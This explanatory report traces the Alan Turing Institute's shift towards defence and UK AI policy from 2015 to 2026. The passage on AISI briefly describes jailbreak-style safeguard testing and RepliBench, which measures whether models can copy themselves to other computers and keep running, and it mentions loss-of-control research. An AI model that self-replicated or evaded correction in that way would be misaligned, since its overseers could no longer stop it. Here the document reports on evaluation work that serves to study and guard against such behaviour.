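# The Alan Turing Institute's Defence Work and the Security Turn in UK AI Policy

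## Two institutes with different purposes, 2015 to 2024

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, a research charity with its headquarters in the British Library in London. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In 2025 and 2026 ministers moved both towards security. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In July 2025 a minister wrote to the Turing, pressing it to put defence, national security and resilience first, and in April 2026 the Turing set up a new defence AI centre. Douglas Gurr, who chairs the Turing, wrote in its *Annual Report 2024-25* that the government had "challenged the Turing to step up our work" on defence and sovereign capabilities.

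The Turing is legally independent and mostly does research with partners, while AISI is part of the state and mostly measures what other organisations' models can do. They are easy to confuse because both are largely publicly funded, employ AI researchers and now have security among their main priorities.

### A charity with one indispensable funder

The Turing began in March 2015 as a joint venture between the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a state funder of research. ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* put the government's backing at £42 million. Each founder gave the institute a five-year grant, according to its 2023 strategy, *Turing 2.0*. The Turing originally focused on data science and added AI to its remit in 2017.

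The Alan Turing Institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. A board of trustees sets the strategy and recruits the chief executive. The trustees must pursue the charity's stated object, which is to further education in the data sciences for the public benefit, and no minister can simply instruct them.

The science ministry funds UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and EPSRC, the part of UKRI that deals with the Turing, pays the institute a core grant. In the year to March 2025 the grant was £17.8 million, about 36% of the Turing's total income of £49.0 million. That share understates how much the Turing depends on EPSRC, because most of the other income is for particular projects. The core grant covers rent, finance, legal staff and any new work the trustees want to start, and it made up about 85% of the income of the charity's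 general fund. At the end of that year the trustees held £11.1 million in free reserves, enough for about seven months given their estimate of £9.2 million for six months of operating costs.

EPSRC is also one of the company's six members, and Kedar Pandya, an EPSRC executive director, advises the board without being a trustee. But EPSRC's grant gives it more influence than these roles do. It cannot order the trustees to do anything, but it can attach conditions to money that they have no obvious way to replace.

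### The defence programme before 2025

The Turing's defence work began before 2025. In August 2015, within days of the institute's opening, GCHQ (2015), the UK's signals intelligence agency, announced a research partnership with it. The two agreed "in principle" to cooperate on training and research, and the agreement covered data-analysis methods for open-access and commercial use.

On 28 June 2017, the Turing announced a broader collaboration with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. Research Professional News' *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership* (2017) listed Joint Forces Command and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, as participants. The collaboration covered intelligent data systems, the security of cyberspace, and data privacy and trust. MI5, the domestic security service, later became a partner.

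Dstl and the Turing went further in July 2022 and opened a joint research centre for defence AI, with money from the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) gave its topics as learning from very little data, war gaming, the limits of AI models, the management of multiple sensors, human-centric AI and ethics. Dstl expected at least five to eight new academic posts. (The centre has gone by several names. Dstl first called it the Defence Centre for AI Research, then the AI Research Centre for Defence, and the Turing's annual report has "Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre".)

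A month earlier the Turing had launched the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which does policy research. According to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), CETaS aims to inform UK security policy with interdisciplinary evidence on new technology. Its first publication dealt with disinformation in the war in Ukraine, and it later studied open-source intelligence, which is gathered from public material.

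The Turing runs its defence and security programme through a trading subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, whose income is a usable measure of the programme's size. The subsidiary took in £14.4 million in 2024-25, about 29% of the group's income. Another £1.0 million came from DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, which works with the same programme but pays the charity directly, bringing the total to roughly 31%. The accounts do not split the average of 433 staff by programme, though the charity charged the subsidiary £8.5 million for staff and other costs, up from £5.8 million the year before. Defence was therefore already close to a third of the Turing's income before the minister's letter, and the security agencies and the Ministry of Defence were paying for it separately from the core grant.

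### How the cyber centre trains a defender

The programme's AI for Cyber Defence research centre works on software that can protect a computer network without waiting for a person. Its main method, according to the Alan Turing Institute's job notice *Research Associate, Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, is deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and gradually favours the actions that score well. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes a program that won the first CAGE Challenge, a public contest in simulated network defence. GCHQ funded the work through the Turing's defence programme.

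The simulated network has nine user machines and four servers across three subnets. An attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker starts with a foothold on one user machine, which the defender can never fully clean, and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

At each turn the defending program receives 52 bits of information, four per machine, which show whether the attacker has scanned or exploited that machine and what access the attacker has. The program then chooses whether to inspect a machine's processes, kill malicious ones, restore the machine to an earlier clean state, set up a decoy service, or only watch the traffic. The best possible score is zero. Each turn, the program loses 0.1 for every ordinary machine on which the attacker has administrator rights, 1 for every such server, and 10 if the attacker is disrupting the operational server. It also loses 1 for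 restoring a machine, which discourages it from wiping every machine as soon as it detects a sign of attack.

Training consists of playing 100-turn games until the score stops improving. The researchers trained one defender against an attacker that knows the network's layout and heads almost straight for the operational server, and another against an attacker that has to explore. They added a small reward for trying actions with uncertain results, which nearly halved the first defender's losses. Finally they trained a controller, which decides at every turn which of the two specialists should act. These are the average scores, where closer to zero is better:

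| Defender | Against the attacker that knows the layout | Against the attacker that explores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First specialist | -10.80 | -61.05 | -35.93 |
| Second specialist | -38.52 | -7.06 | -22.79 |
| Controller | -11.01 | -5.84 | -8.43 |
| Specialist chosen with perfect knowledge of the attacker | -10.70 | -6.12 | -8.41 |
| Specialist chosen at random | -41.68 | -33.52 | -37.60 |

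Each specialist does well against the opponent it trained on and badly against the other. The controller recovers almost all of the lost performance and does about as well as a defender that knows in advance who is attacking. In the contest's 100-turn games, it averaged -8.09 against the better-informed attacker, a smaller penalty than for a single turn of disruption. Foley and Highnam conclude that on average the operational server is never compromised. This slightly overstates the result, since a few games with several turns of disruption could go unnoticed in an average over 1,000 games.

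The larger limitation is that everything happens on one small network against scripted opponents. A standard program of this type takes a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot move to a bigger network. At the Turing, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) worked on that problem in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They treated each machine as a separate object and used a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to handle any number of them. They trained it on simulated networks of 10, 20 and 40 machines, and it also performed well on sizes not used in training.

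*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, describes two gaps between simulators and real networks. The simulated machines, users and attackers may be unrealistic, and the translation of a messy network into observations, actions and scores may leave out what matters. The researchers do not see the learning algorithms as the main bottleneck.

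*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by CETaS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had examined the same field. In its summary, CSET called autonomous cyber defence a long-term ambition that was still years away. The cyber centre was therefore doing serious early-stage research and had not yet produced a system ready to install at a power station.

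### The 2023 strategy and the five-year review

By 2023 the Turing had links with 38 universities and had run several hundred projects. Its new strategy, published that March, tried to narrow its work to three equal "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and the transformation of healthcare. Despite this aim, the strategy also promised training and public engagement and set out ten guiding principles.

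Meanwhile, EPSRC commissioned an independent panel to review the institute. The panel worked from May to December 2023, and EPSRC published its findings the next year, with replies, as the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired it. The other six members were Julia Black of the London School of Economics, Alistair Fitt of Oxford Brookes University, Jonathan Legh-Smith of UK Quantum, Sarah Sharples, the Department for Transport's chief scientific adviser, and Patrick Baker and Veronica Bowman of Dstl, a partner in the Turing's own defence programme. Dstl's two seats out of seven should not be given too much weight, because the panel's main complaints concerned governance and money, and two separate UKRI audits came to similar findings.

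The panel liked much of the research. It singled out Project Bluebird (which develops AI for air traffic control), the Turing Way (an open handbook on reproducible data science), and the institute's group of research software engineers. It also praised CETaS for bringing policymakers and researchers together in a way that ordinary research grants would not easily allow.

The panel called the governance a "hindrance". The founding agreement slowed change by drawing the trustees into operational decisions and giving each of them a veto. It also favoured the founding universities on the board, although by then they no longer contributed core funding. Other universities told the panel that they felt shut out or saw the Turing as a competitor for grants. The panel could not tell from the documents how the Turing had spent its core funding, and it found no financial plan for the next five years.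 It mentioned only in passing a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation.

Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024) noted that two harsher critics, Tony Blair and William Hague, had recently recommended winding down the institute's functions, arguing that it had not kept the UK at the cutting edge. The panel instead recommended five more years of core funding, at no less than £15 million a year, conditional on new governance, a clearer strategy, an implementation plan and a financial plan.

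The Turing rewrote its constitution in February 2024. Founding members can now only nominate candidates for the board, which makes the appointments. There must be at least as many independent trustees as members' nominees, and the independent chair has the casting vote. The Chancellor announced £100 million for the institute. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* lists health, the environment and defence among the areas the money would support. EPSRC made the award in May 2024. It runs to March 2029, rises from £18 million in the first year to £22 million in the last, and includes a midpoint review.

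The conditions affected the Turing's work. During 2024-25 it reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. Jean Innes, then its chief executive, attributed the new direction to the board and said it was in line with EPSRC's conditions. The trustees made the decision knowing the funder's requirements. When ministers wanted more defence work from the Turing in 2025, they therefore had a recent example of how to change its direction.

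### AISI and the testing of models

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. That November, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI answers directly to ministers, with no trustees or university members in between. Its original purpose was to find out what new models could do and how they might cause serious harm, so that the government did not have to rely on the developers' word. It was not a regulator, and it depended on companies agreeing to give it access.

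A test of this kind, usually called a model evaluation, starts from a specific worry, such as that a model could help someone break into computer systems. The testers turn the worry into tasks with checkable answers. They might put the model in a sealed-off network, give it a command line, and ask it to retrieve a hidden string of text from a protected server. They run the task many times, at several levels of difficulty, and compare the success rate with that of earlier models or of people with known skills. For biology or chemistry, they may use questions written by experts, or a trial in which only some novices have the model's help. Separate tests of safeguards check whether a determined user can get the model to answer requests it should refuse.

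A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions or tools might have led to success.

Both institutes therefore put AI programs into simulated networks, which can add to the confusion between them. The cyber centre does this to build programs that defend networks better, and AISI does it to learn how dangerous other developers' models might be. The review panel noted at the time that nobody had settled how the Turing should relate to neighbouring organisations, including the weeks-old AI Safety Institute. The panel asked EPSRC, DSIT and the Turing to define the Turing's role by March 2024.

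## The Action Plan, the renaming of AISI and the Defence Review, January to June 2025

In January 2025, about a year after the review panel had asked for a clear division of work, the government published a national plan for AI. It contained detailed proposals for AISI but only one sentence on the Turing.

### A growth plan with a security argument at the end

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Assured (2025) noted that he had helped design the taskforce that became AISI. Ministers commissioned him within days of the July 2024 election. The plan has 50 recommendations, and ministers answered all of them the day it was published, in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They agreed to 47, partly agreed to two, and answered the last, on copyright, with a consultation.

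Most of the plan is about economic growth. Clifford thought AI could be the government's most powerful tool for raising it. He wanted the UK to build data centres faster, open up public data, train tens of thousands of specialists and get public services to buy and use AI. He put the possible gain from wider adoption at £400 billion by 2030. That figure comes from *Google's Impact in the UK*, a report by the consultancy Public First, so it deserves some caution.

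The security argument comes in the third and last part of the Action Plan. The computing power behind the leading AI models had grown about 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024, and Clifford thought similar growth by 2029 was likely. At that pace, he argued, AI would by then be a dominant factor in national security and the economy, and whoever controlled the leading systems would decide how they worked and what values they reflected. He thought private investors would not fund a British challenger on their own because it would start so far behind, so the state would have to help create one. He took Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s as examples.

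The Action Plan was a plan for growth, but it also made an argument about security. It argued that the companies that would bring in jobs and investment would also keep the UK from depending on decisions made abroad. This argument was mostly about security of supply and had little to do with attacks or weapons.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if AI becomes vital to national security, the UK would not necessarily need its own frontier company, because contracts, alliances and freely available models can also secure access. Clifford wrote only that national champions "may be" critical by the end of the decade, and one of his examples of a local winner was DeepMind, which Google owns.

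His final recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI. It would invest in companies, form joint ventures, and offer partners computing power, public data and help recruiting from abroad. It would also arrange "deep collaboration with the national security community". In exchange, the UK would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. The government accepted the recommendation in softer terms, offering to "help build relationships" between the companies and the security agencies.

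Clifford recommended that AISI continue to grow and do more research on model evaluations, foundational safety and society's resilience to AI. He wanted any new regulation to preserve the trust it had built with developers. Ministers agreed to settle AISI's funding in the coming spending reviews and to consult on a law for the most powerful models. They also said they intended to make AISI a statutory body.

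Clifford asked the government to consider the Turing's "full potential" within the wider set of institutions. Ministers agreed and promised an update in autumn 2025, but committed no money. Neither they nor Clifford mentioned defence in connection with the Turing.

### What counts as sovereign, and what the money has bought

Sovereign capability means AI that the UK can build, run or inspect without needing a foreign supplier's consent. Clifford's Action Plan defines only one part of this, sovereign compute, as computing power that the public sector owns or allocates. He expected it to be the smallest part of the UK's supply, with the rest coming from private data centres in Britain and capacity in friendly countries. Its uses would include research and keeping critical services running if the market failed.

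He still wanted the public research network to grow at least 20-fold by 2030. He expected a pound to buy eight times as much computation by then, so at 2030 prices the processors would cost about two and a half times as much.

Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK, in *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, that a country needs control over data, infrastructure, models and applications as well as computing power. A business that hosts its systems in Britain and can switch suppliers has what Magimay calls operational sovereignty, but a strategic dependency remains if the most capable models belong to companies elsewhere. A British data centre that runs an American model therefore meets only part of this definition of sovereignty.

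The Sovereign AI Unit shows the same tension. Its first announced product, in February 2025, was an agreement with Anthropic, an American company, on uses of AI in public services and science. Clifford's plan allowed for partnerships with existing frontier companies, but this one did little to reduce dependence. In January 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was still calling the unit "newly established" in his foreword to the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*. He promised that it would now use up to £500 million in funding to help British AI companies grow. Its investment in Fractile was much closer to what Clifford had in mind. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that the unit invested in the company, which develops AI chips in Bristol and London, in November 2026.

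On 8 June 2026 Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, launched a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan for computing capacity and chip design, as The News International reported in *UK launches $1.5 billion AI plan focused on supercomputing, chip development* (2026). Starmer announced a sovereign compute strategy alongside it, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

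After Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, SC Media UK described an "AI sovereignty plan" worth £1.1 billion, with £750 million of it for a national supercomputer and domestic chips. The total and contents match the June funding, so this is probably the same money under another name.

The case for spending it had grown stronger, though. MPs had warned that the UK might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology. In October 2026 the Treasury announced a further package of more than £600 million. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a minister's explanation that the UK must not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

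### AISI gets a new name

Kyle announced the change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave the official reason, which was that the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

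Kyle also had an economic reason. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but argued that the growth promised in the Action Plan would be impossible unless the UK reduced AI's risks. He repeated the point ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee (DSIT, 2025), and in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). Clifford had argued that economic strength would make the country secure, whereas Kyle argued roughly the reverse, that people would only adopt AI if the government protected them from it.

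The practical changes were modest. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office and study, among other things, how to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI. AISI would also work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier models. Its other partners would include the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a government-backed partnership on the security of AI systems, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cyber security. The announcement gave no budget or deadlines. It did not mention the Turing, although the Turing had been Dstl's partner for years.

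The most disputed sentence was that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". People have often misreported it. Assured, for example, reported that AISI would no longer address bias or misinformation, but the press release does not mention misinformation. The sentence also does not forbid AISI to study either subject it names. Still, the government explicitly excluded bias as a focus, which matters to people whom an automated system might treat unfairly. Kyle insisted in the same release that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the exclusion was mainly a political signal.

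### Did AISI abandon safety?

Critics made two complaints, one of them about the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. The institute, an American research group, warned that such models have security weaknesses. The Defence Review soon showed that the institute was right about the government's direction, but its statement was less fair to AISI, whose stated task with Dstl was to assess risks, not to deploy models.

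The other complaint was that "security" would push out older worries about AI systems themselves, which a criminal misuse team does not address. These worries cover misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it.

AISI's published work is the best evidence on this complaint, and most of it counts against it. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, its researchers released RepliBench, which tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Models managed many of the separate steps but could not yet complete the whole process reliably. In July AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, raised with outside partners, for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December covered loss of control alongside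 biology and cyber-attacks. It also covered political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots, which are hard to describe as security topics in Kyle's sense.

The charge of abandonment is therefore wrong about misalignment and loss of control. It is stronger for bias, because the government had openly said that AISI would not focus on it. Publications also can't show whether ministers act on AISI's findings or whether developers will keep giving it access. The statutory footing promised in January 2025 would help more with both than any choice of name.

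### AI in the Defence Review

The government published *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* in June and accepted all 62 of its recommendations. Three outsiders led the review: former NATO secretary-general George Robertson, retired general Richard Barrons and foreign policy expert Fiona Hill. They called a shift towards AI and autonomous systems an "immediate priority" for the conventional forces, citing the war in Ukraine.

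Their most specific AI project is the digital targeting web. The navy, army and air force have largely separate systems for finding and attacking targets. The web would put these systems on a shared network with common data, so that information from any sensor can reach any commander and any suitable weapon. For example, a ship's radar or a satellite might detect a target. Software would then help a commander compare the options, which might include an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber-attack. The reviewers wanted a basic working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The Ministry of Defence had already promised more than £1 billion in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*.

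They also wanted the ministry to spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), by a member of the review team, calls this the first formal protection for future needs in any defence review. The 10% covers new technology in general, with no minimum for AI. The Chancellor had already announced it in March 2025, along with £400 million a year for UK Defence Innovation, a new body that buys commercial technology for the forces. The UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* did count more than £2 billion of related funding, for autonomous systems, as new.

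The reviewers told the ministry to take part in the Action Plan "wherever possible". In their chapter on innovation, they proposed turning Dstl into a smaller research organisation that would concentrate its staff on a few subjects, chiefly chemical and biological defence, and rely on universities for much of the rest. That could have been an opportunity for the Turing, but the chapter mentions neither the Turing nor AISI.

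*The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, a paper from the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), pointed out that most of the targets concerned new institutions and processes. Such targets are easy to check but are a poor guide to whether the forces fight any better.

### What the defence money amounted to

The budget was the first target to be delayed. The government had promised an investment plan for autumn 2025 but did not publish the *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) until 30 June 2026, a delay noted by the technology trade association techUK (2026). In *PM speech announcing the Defence Investment Plan*, Starmer (2026) said the plan delivered on the Review and went "further still".

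The Defence Investment Plan increased funding for the targeting web, but it is unclear by how much. In the UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, ministers told Parliament that the web would get nearly £2 billion. Janes, a defence publisher, reported £1.8 billion in additional money, while techUK's *DefTech and the DIP* gave the increase as £740 million. The smaller figure might be what the plan added to the original £1 billion, or the two might cover different periods. Different periods could also explain the gap in figures for the digital backbone, the networks and data systems that the web runs on, for which Janes gave £5.5 billion and techUK £1.8 billion up to 2030.

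Funding specifically for AI is easier to identify but much smaller. The law firm CMS's *UK Defence Investment Plan* listed a £200 million AI investment fund inside UK Defence Innovation. Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* listed £200 million for two AI projects, Taskforce RAID (a team for rapid AI delivery) and Project FRONTIER. These may well be the same £200 million. CMS put the whole plan at £298 billion, so the dedicated AI money is less than 0.1% of it. That share understates the role of AI, since the targeting web and the £5 billion for drones also depend on AI.

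| Promise in June 2025 | Target | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment plan | Autumn 2025 | Published 30 June 2026 |
| Digital targeting web | Basic version in 2026, delivery in 2027 | Army used it in a May 2026 exercise (Janes); gaps remain (RUSI) |
| Centre for uncrewed systems | Initial capability by February 2026 | Open in Swindon |
| Digital Warfighter group, to deploy with front-line troops | July 2026 | Still to be created as of 30 June (Dods) |
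| UK Defence Innovation | At least £400 million a year | £1.6 billion in total (CMS) |
| Protected AI investment fund | No date | £200 million (CMS) |

*The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, by Noah Sylvia, published by RUSI on 3 November 2026, is the most careful public assessment of the web. It found strong foundations and real technical progress, but also gaps in implementation. It recommended that the web's leaders get more authority over budgets and publish the technical standards that companies must build to, and that the forces test the whole system at a realistic scale. It also described the web as an initiative that would never produce a single finished product, and the web's leaders aim to improve the forces' fighting ability by 2030. The ministry could therefore declare the web delivered in 2027 with much of the work still to do.

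### One policy or three?

The three decisions arguably form one policy. The same government made them within six months and presented each as part of the Plan for Change, its programme of national goals. Kyle used the Action Plan to justify AISI's new name, and the Defence Review called on the ministry to help carry it out.

The case against is stronger, at least for the first half of 2025. Clifford was worried about dependence on foreign companies, Kyle about criminals and hostile states misusing AI, and the reviewers about losing a war. These worries can call for different policies. A ministry that wants to field AI quickly may want the best American model available, which would deepen the dependence that worried Clifford. AISI's tests may also give it reasons to wait. The decisions had no common budget or timetable either. In January Clifford still called AISI the AI *Safety* Institute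 and asked it for more research on societal resilience, with no hint that ministers would rename and refocus it a month later.

It is therefore more accurate to say that the three policies happened to converge and that the government joined them up afterwards. In July 2026 Burnham's ministers were combining chips, drones and AI in one industrial strategy, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026). That October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put growth, home-grown companies and protection from threats into a single package. Nothing so coherent existed in June 2025, and neither Clifford's plan nor Kyle's announcement had contained any request for the Turing to do defence work.

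## The Turing is redirected to defence and resilience, July 2025 to November 2026

In early July 2025, a month after the Defence Review, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Gurr that the Turing should put defence, national security and sovereign capabilities first. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, quoted much of the letter. Kyle wanted an executive team with "a relevant background and sector knowledge to lead this transition". He accepted that the Turing was independent, but argued that an institute so reliant on public money had to give the public value for it.

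### The terms of the letter

Kyle wrote that the Turing should keep the funding it needed for its existing reforms. But the government might review the longer-term arrangement as early as 2026, and further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The £100 million award was only a year old and meant to last until 2029.

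Kyle could not have withdrawn that money himself. A comment piece in UnHerd (2025) pointed out that the law bars ministers from interfering in UKRI's funding decisions once they have approved its overall strategy. The threat therefore depended on UKRI and EPSRC agreeing with him, or at least on the trustees expecting them to.

Kyle offered to hold the government's security and defence research funding at its current level for three years, place more government defence and security staff inside the institute, and supply new research problems. Inflation would slightly reduce the value of that funding each year, and defence already brought in nearly a third of the Turing's income. To raise that share much further, the trustees would have to spend the core grant on defence or cut other work. Kyle acknowledged this in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security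 following Peter Kyle intervention*, writing that non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented".

The government may also have wanted the Turing's funding to count towards NATO's spending target. It had just committed to spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, of which up to 1.5% can go on security-related investment. When the BBC asked whether the Turing's funding would now count, Downing Street did not rule it out, saying only that the 1.5% would include investments in the resilience of society.

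### The reply, and the projects that had already gone

Innes and Gurr published their answer to Kyle on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the defence work, which they called their duty at a time of national need, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They also said they would continue environmental and health research where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. The Stack reported that they had set up a working group of senior officials and Turing staff. In a letter described in Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*, Gurr maintained that defence should not be the institute's "sole focus".

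On 4 September Innes announced that she would leave once the restructuring finished later that year. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) quoted her as saying it was "the right time for new leadership". Kyle had asked for new leadership, and she had also faced opposition from staff. At the end of 2024, 93 employees, about a fifth of the staff, had signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership team. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in the September 2025 reshuffle, but the government kept the policy. On 18 September the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament, in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), that the Turing still needed to move further from a broad portfolio to a "more focused model".

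The Turing announced its new science programme in late October. The 78 projects it had closed, completed or spun out were part of the 2024-25 cull that followed EPSRC's conditions. Computer Weekly linked their loss to Kyle's letter, but Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, had said in April 2025, three months before Kyle wrote, that only 22 of 104 projects would continue. Kyle's letter had more influence on what would replace the 78 projects.

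The replacement programme still covered health and the environment as well as defence and national security, according to Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025). Its main new item was a mission to protect critical national infrastructure, such as energy and transport, from cyber-attacks. The Turing also planned more work with the security agencies on protective sensing, strategic threat assessment and the security of AI. The institute had started to describe its civilian research in the government's terms as well. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reports that the environmental team would build "sovereign capability" in forecasting.

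The board also hired Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore who had commanded the RAF's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to recommend how the Turing could best support the government's plans for AI in defence and intelligence. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025) reported the appointment, and the board expected his advice in November 2025. It is unclear what he recommended or how much of it the trustees adopted. Five months later, UKRI summarised its own review of the institute and did not mention him.

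### Was the focus too narrow?

The sharpest public critic was Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI. He did not object to the Turing doing some defence work, but he told Times Higher Education (*UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025) that making it "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute was a perversion of its original mission. He also thought the government was using the change of focus to hide a failure of management. He wanted a national institute that could give ministers dispassionate advice on AI ethics and regulation, and thought that ability would now be hard to recover.

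A member of staff who had consulted colleagues objected that AI is useful across many national priorities and that one area is "too narrow" for a national institute. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned that the change could shut out many researchers and eventually lead people to stop seeing the Turing as the national institute. Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* instead proposed leaving the Turing's civilian research alone and creating a separate institute for defence AI with specialist oversight.

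DSIT answered that the Turing was "heavily reliant on public funding", so it was fair for the government to have some input. That is a reasonable case for giving the government a say, but it doesn't show that defence is the best use of the money, since taxpayers also benefit from better hospitals and flood warnings. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK arm, argued more directly to the BBC that the country was in an AI arms race and should put all its resources into staying ahead. Palantir supplies software to the armed forces, so he was not a neutral judge.

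A better case for the change rests on a test that Kyle set in his letter and the Turing accepted in its August reply. The institute was to do research that industry and individual universities could not or would not do. Many universities can study AI in medicine, but few have worked jointly with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence for ten years or had officials from those organisations working alongside their researchers. By this test, defence is a sensible speciality for the Turing.

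But independent policy advice arguably passes the same test, and it seems to have been among the first work to lose support. After Innes resigned, the Turing's leaders allegedly told a staff meeting that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. They reportedly said at first that health and environmental work might continue on non-government money, but later that the institute had to concentrate on the government's priorities. If these accounts are right, Clement-Jones exaggerated how exclusive the defence focus was in September 2025 but correctly identified which work was most at risk.

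Ministers still described the Turing as a broad institute that autumn. Baroness Lloyd was asked whether the new cyber-defence work would take money from other research. In her answer of 12 November, published on Parallel Parliament, she said defence was one of three grand challenges, alongside health and the environment, but did not guarantee funding for the other two.

### The complaint to the Charity Commission

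In a separate dispute over how the trustees ran the institute, staff complained in the summer of 2025 to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public funds and failing to deliver the charity's mission, according to BBC reporting that Times Higher Education cited. The Stack reported that staff also thought the institute was in danger of collapse and that the trustees had not provided direction or ensured accountability.

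The leadership replied that an outside investigation had found no substance in the claims. In March 2026 the Commission closed its case with regulatory advice to the trustees and said it would keep monitoring governance, according to AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review*. Such advice sets out how trustees should meet their duties. It is much milder than a statutory inquiry, in which the Commission can suspend trustees or freeze a charity's accounts.

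This outcome gave neither side a clear win. The Commission evidently saw no need to use its strongest powers, but it thought the trustees needed guidance, which suggests the complaint had some substance. The staff were also not the first to worry about accountability, since the 2024 review panel had been unable to trace how the Turing spent its core funding.

AcademicJobs also reports that Gurr resigned as chair on 1 April 2026. The site may not be fully reliable, since it says about 25% of projects closed or transferred, while the Turing's own figures imply about 75%. If the date is right, Gurr left shortly before the institute's main funder delivered its verdict.

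### UKRI asks for a single purpose

That verdict came the same month, in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. UKRI described the midterm review as independent, although it had conducted the review itself and is the parent body of the Turing's core funder. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" and praised the institute's people and partnerships, but concluded that overall strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory".

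The panel made five main recommendations:

- a clear mission with a single purpose, and national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger governance and a more transparent way of setting priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- better engagement with the main stakeholders, including seats for them on the board
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC

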